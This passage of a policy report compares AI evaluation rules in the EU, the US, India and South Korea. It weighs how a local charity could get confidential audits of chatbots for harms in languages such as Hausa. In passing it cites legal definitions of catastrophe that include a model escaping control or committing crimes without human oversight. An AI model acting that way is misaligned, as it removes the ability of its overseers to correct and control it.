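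Enforcement began on 2 August 2026, with fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Later that month the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates them to 29 August, but Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August. Some of the requests concerned independent outside evaluations, so the AI Office should soon know how developers interpret "appropriate".

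Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that in November the Commission was still asking OpenAI and Anthropic about recent safety incidents. Uuk also describes an open letter in which Pour Demain and other groups warn that the most demanding duties depend on developers' own declarations, and urge the EU to build the capacity to verify them. Pour Demain has a stake in this because it designs tools for such verification, but the criticism is fair.

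The AI Act's separate rules on "high-risk" uses come closer to covering everyday harms. Some organisations will have to assess how a high-risk system could affect people's fundamental rights before they start using it. Legislators have postponed this duty until December 2027, and the organisation carries out the assessment itself.

### The United States

California's frontier AI law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, New York's governor signed the act's final form in March 2026, after negotiations that brought it close to California's law. Both states require large developers to publish a safety framework and reports on their models. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* calls the required frameworks and reports identical.

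MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations* notes that neither New York's nor California's final law requires independent audits, although New York's original bill would have made large developers hire independent auditors and California's AI policy group recommended audits. Developers only have to disclose how far outside evaluators were involved in assessing catastrophic risks, so a developer that used none can comply by reporting that.

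The two laws share a definition of catastrophic risk that leaves out nearly all local harms. In SB 53, it means a single incident that contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than \$1 billion in damage. The incident must also involve weapons of mass destruction, a cyber-attack or serious crime by a model acting without human oversight, or a model escaping control. If a chatbot gave 200 parents in separate homes the same wrong dose for their children, the harm would not meet this definition, even if all the children died.

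Federal testing is officially voluntary. A June 2026 executive order called for a framework under which developers give the government access to their top models up to 30 days before release. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) argues that the framework works like a licence in practice, because the government has also used export controls to make a developer withdraw models. The administration has refused to release information about the framework, so outsiders can't tell whether the tests include anything in Hausa.

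Three federal proposals would go further, but none had become law by early December 2026. *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), from the news site Transformer, compares Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could have models tested and block dangerous ones. The MONITOR Act would also require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside the companies and make developers liable when a model's unintended actions harm outsiders. None of the three proposals includes an obvious role for a Nigerian charity.

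### Promises about languages and outside testing

The clearest promise to test for local harms came from the February 2026 AI summit in New Delhi. According to The Statesman's *‘New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments’* (2026), the commitments are to strengthen multilingual and contextual evaluations so that AI works across languages and cultures, and to share anonymised data on how people use AI.

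Fortune (2026) describes the commitments as voluntary. Bhatia and colleagues welcome the promise on languages but fear it will become a box-ticking exercise without independent evaluators. A developer could keep the promise by running a translated test in private.

Industry has already taken up the promise, but in a way that does little for the Hausa charity. The Frontier Model Forum's July 2026 brief cites the New Delhi commitments to support multilingual tests for weapons and cyber-attacks. Those tests are worth having, because an attacker can write in Hausa too, but a health ministry could not use them to find out whether parents get safe advice.

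Tests under the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, from November 2026, will also concentrate on cyber-attacks, weapons and loss of control, according to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026). BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* lists six countries and ten companies as signatories, including OpenAI and Anthropic but not Google or Meta. Developers promise to let qualified independent experts evaluate their models, but only "where appropriate". The declaration is not binding, and a law professor told Global News, in *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?*, that it will never work without regulators to follow it up.

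The signatories of the Paris Call agreed to put non-sensitive results into a public repository in a standard format, which could help local organisations. A total such as "30 dangerous answers out of 600" reveals almost nothing about the prompts, so the charity could publish it there if the organisers accepted results on everyday harms.

### Rules where the harm happens

Countries outside Europe and the United States could write their own rules. South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, covers more ordinary harms than the American laws. As enacted, it treats some uses of AI in health care, hiring and lending as "high-impact". Companies that provide such systems must make an effort to get them verified or certified beforehand, but this is a weak duty, and a general chatbot that answers questions about medicines may not count as high-impact. However, public bodies must give priority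 to products that have passed when buying, which gives developers a commercial reason to accept a test.

India's AI Governance Guidelines of November 2025 rely on existing laws and voluntary measures. Nigeria's Data Protection Act limits what the charity and the developer may do with patients' information, but it does not cover whether a chatbot's advice is safe.

The main rules and promises compare as follows.

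| Instrument | Must an outsider test? | What access must the developer give? | Are local harms covered? | May a local organisation take part? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | yes for signatories, with two exceptions | "appropriate" access, possibly to internals | only if they amount to systemic risk in the EU | yes, if it qualifies and the developer chooses it |
| European Commission's own tests | no, but the Commission may | up to everything employees have, with logging off | the same limit | as an appointed expert |
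| California and New York laws | no | none | no, apart from catastrophes | no formal role |
| US federal framework | no | voluntary access for the government before release | not public | no obvious role |
| New Delhi commitments | no | none specified | yes | if a developer invites it |
| Paris Call | promised "where appropriate" | access for qualified independent experts | not a priority | possibly, as a qualified expert |
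| South Korea's AI Basic Act | developers must make an effort | none specified | some, in high-impact uses | no specific role |

The binding duties in Europe and the two American states therefore mainly concern catastrophes, while the promise to test across languages and cultures is voluntary. South Korea is a partial exception.

There is a reasonable case for this division. A biological weapon threatens every country, so one good test benefits everyone, whereas legislators in Brussels or Sacramento can't list what counts as harmful advice in thousands of languages. Ordinary law also deals with many local harms already, through rules on medicines, consumer protection and defamation. But a regulator in Abuja may have no practical way to enforce such rules against a developer in California, and may not even learn of the harm unless somebody tests the model.

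### How could small countries get access?

New international bodies might eventually help. In September 2026, twenty countries, including South Africa and Turkey, called for UN members to explore an institution that could set standards and enable verification (Karadeglija, 2026, *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI*). Canada has also proposed a "technology stability board" to evaluate models before release, but the board did not yet exist that month, according to Narcity's *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization*. Both ideas were responses to fears about the most powerful models, so local harms might get less attention. Four other arrangements look easier to start.

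#### A condition of public purchasing

A ministry that buys a chatbot can make a confidential audit part of the tender, so that a developer that refuses loses the sale. The tender would have to state the pass mark in advance. For example, the ministry could accept a chatbot that gives at most 6 dangerous answers to the charity's 600 hidden prompts. If the prompts are independent, a chatbot with a true failure rate of 0.5% would pass about 97% of the time:

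$$\sum_{k=0}^{6}\binom{600}{k}(0.005)^k(0.995)^{600-k} \approx 0.97.$$

A model with a true rate of 2% would pass only about 4% of the time. The contract should also require a new test whenever the developer changes the model, and let the ministry cancel if the developer refuses.

The condition covers only the product the ministry buys. Parents may go on using the free version, which could have different safeguards. If the contract is small, it may attract no bids.

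#### A national safety institute as host

An institute can keep technical staff and secure computers that a charity can't afford. The Frontier Model Forum, writing about weapons and cyber-attacks, considers national institutes well placed to bring together native-speaking experts and provide secure infrastructure. Singapore's test of Gemini shows that a developer will also work with a national institute on local content.

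Ten institutes and government bodies cooperate in an international network. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* reports that members agree evaluations should consider different languages and cultures. Kenya is the only African member, so the Hausa charity might have to ask Kenya's institute to host its test. That could work well, since Kenya has no obvious stake in a dispute between a Nigerian ministry and an American company. An institute may be less willing to host a test of whether a chatbot repeats its own government's election falsehoods.

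An institute without legal powers depends on the developer's goodwill. The European Commission has legal powers, but it can use them only for the EU's purposes.

#### A regional body

Several small countries could give a joint body the power to demand access, as EU members have done. A developer might ignore one small country but would find it harder to leave a market of hundreds of millions of people. The body could also keep a list of approved local organisations, so each charity would not have to prove its competence again.

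But a regional bloc may not include every country where a language is spoken. The obvious host for West Africa is ECOWAS, the regional economic bloc, which Niger left in January 2025. ECOWAS could therefore require a Hausa audit for Nigeria but not for Niger, where Hausa is also spoken. Regional laws also take years to negotiate, and all the members have to agree on which harms matter.

#### A shared enclave service

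A neutral organisation could run one enclave service for many charities and ministries. It would rent machines in a data centre that no tested developer controls, use standard contracts, and have independent engineers review the code. A charity would bring its prompts and scoring rules and would not need its own engineers. Hurel and colleagues recommend common security controls and a shared vocabulary for access, which would make the service easier to build.

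The service would also attract attackers, because it might handle several developers' weights and dozens of hidden benchmarks. It should start a fresh enclave for each audit and keep no data afterwards. The service could not force developers to take part, so it would work best alongside one of the other arrangements. For example, a ministry could require the audit in its tender and name the service as the place to run it. This combination seems the most practical for a country like Nigeria, because it needs neither a new law nor a new national laboratory.

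### Should the law name a technology?

Regulators who want confidential audits could require enclaves. This would be clearer than requiring "appropriate" access, which leaves a reluctant developer a lot of room for interpretation. Naming the technology would also stop a company from offering its own privacy promise as an equivalent.

The case against such a rule is stronger. Researchers broke the protections of both Intel's and AMD's enclaves in 2025, and legislators can't amend a statute every time this happens. The alternatives are also changing quickly. Legislators writing a law in 2024 would probably have dismissed zero-knowledge proofs as too slow, but by late 2026 the proofs looked practical for an audit of 600 prompts. In January 2026, Charnock and colleagues still thought that enclaves and proofs would have to become more efficient and less burdensome before anyone could rely on them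 at scale. The Gemini pilot has since resolved part of this concern, but only for a small model on one GPU.

A mandate could also do harm. It would make every country's audits depend on the few companies that make suitable chips, all currently American. It might exclude a charity that could run a good test through a trusted intermediary. And a developer could technically comply by running a weak test of its own choice in a highly secure enclave.

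Legislators would do better to require results. For a confidential audit, the rule could have four parts:

- The developer can neither read nor keep the hidden prompts.
- The evaluator can't copy the weights.
- Evidence that others can check ties the score to a particular version of the product.
- The report names everyone whose honesty the result depends on, and the developer may not be the only party vouching for the test.

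The EU Code already uses this approach to protect weights. It lists specific security measures, including attested enclaves, but lets a developer substitute others that achieve the same objective. A regulator could publish a similar list for protecting prompts and update it as researchers find new attacks. The fourth part of the rule would have required someone other than Google to verify the attestation in the Gemini pilot.
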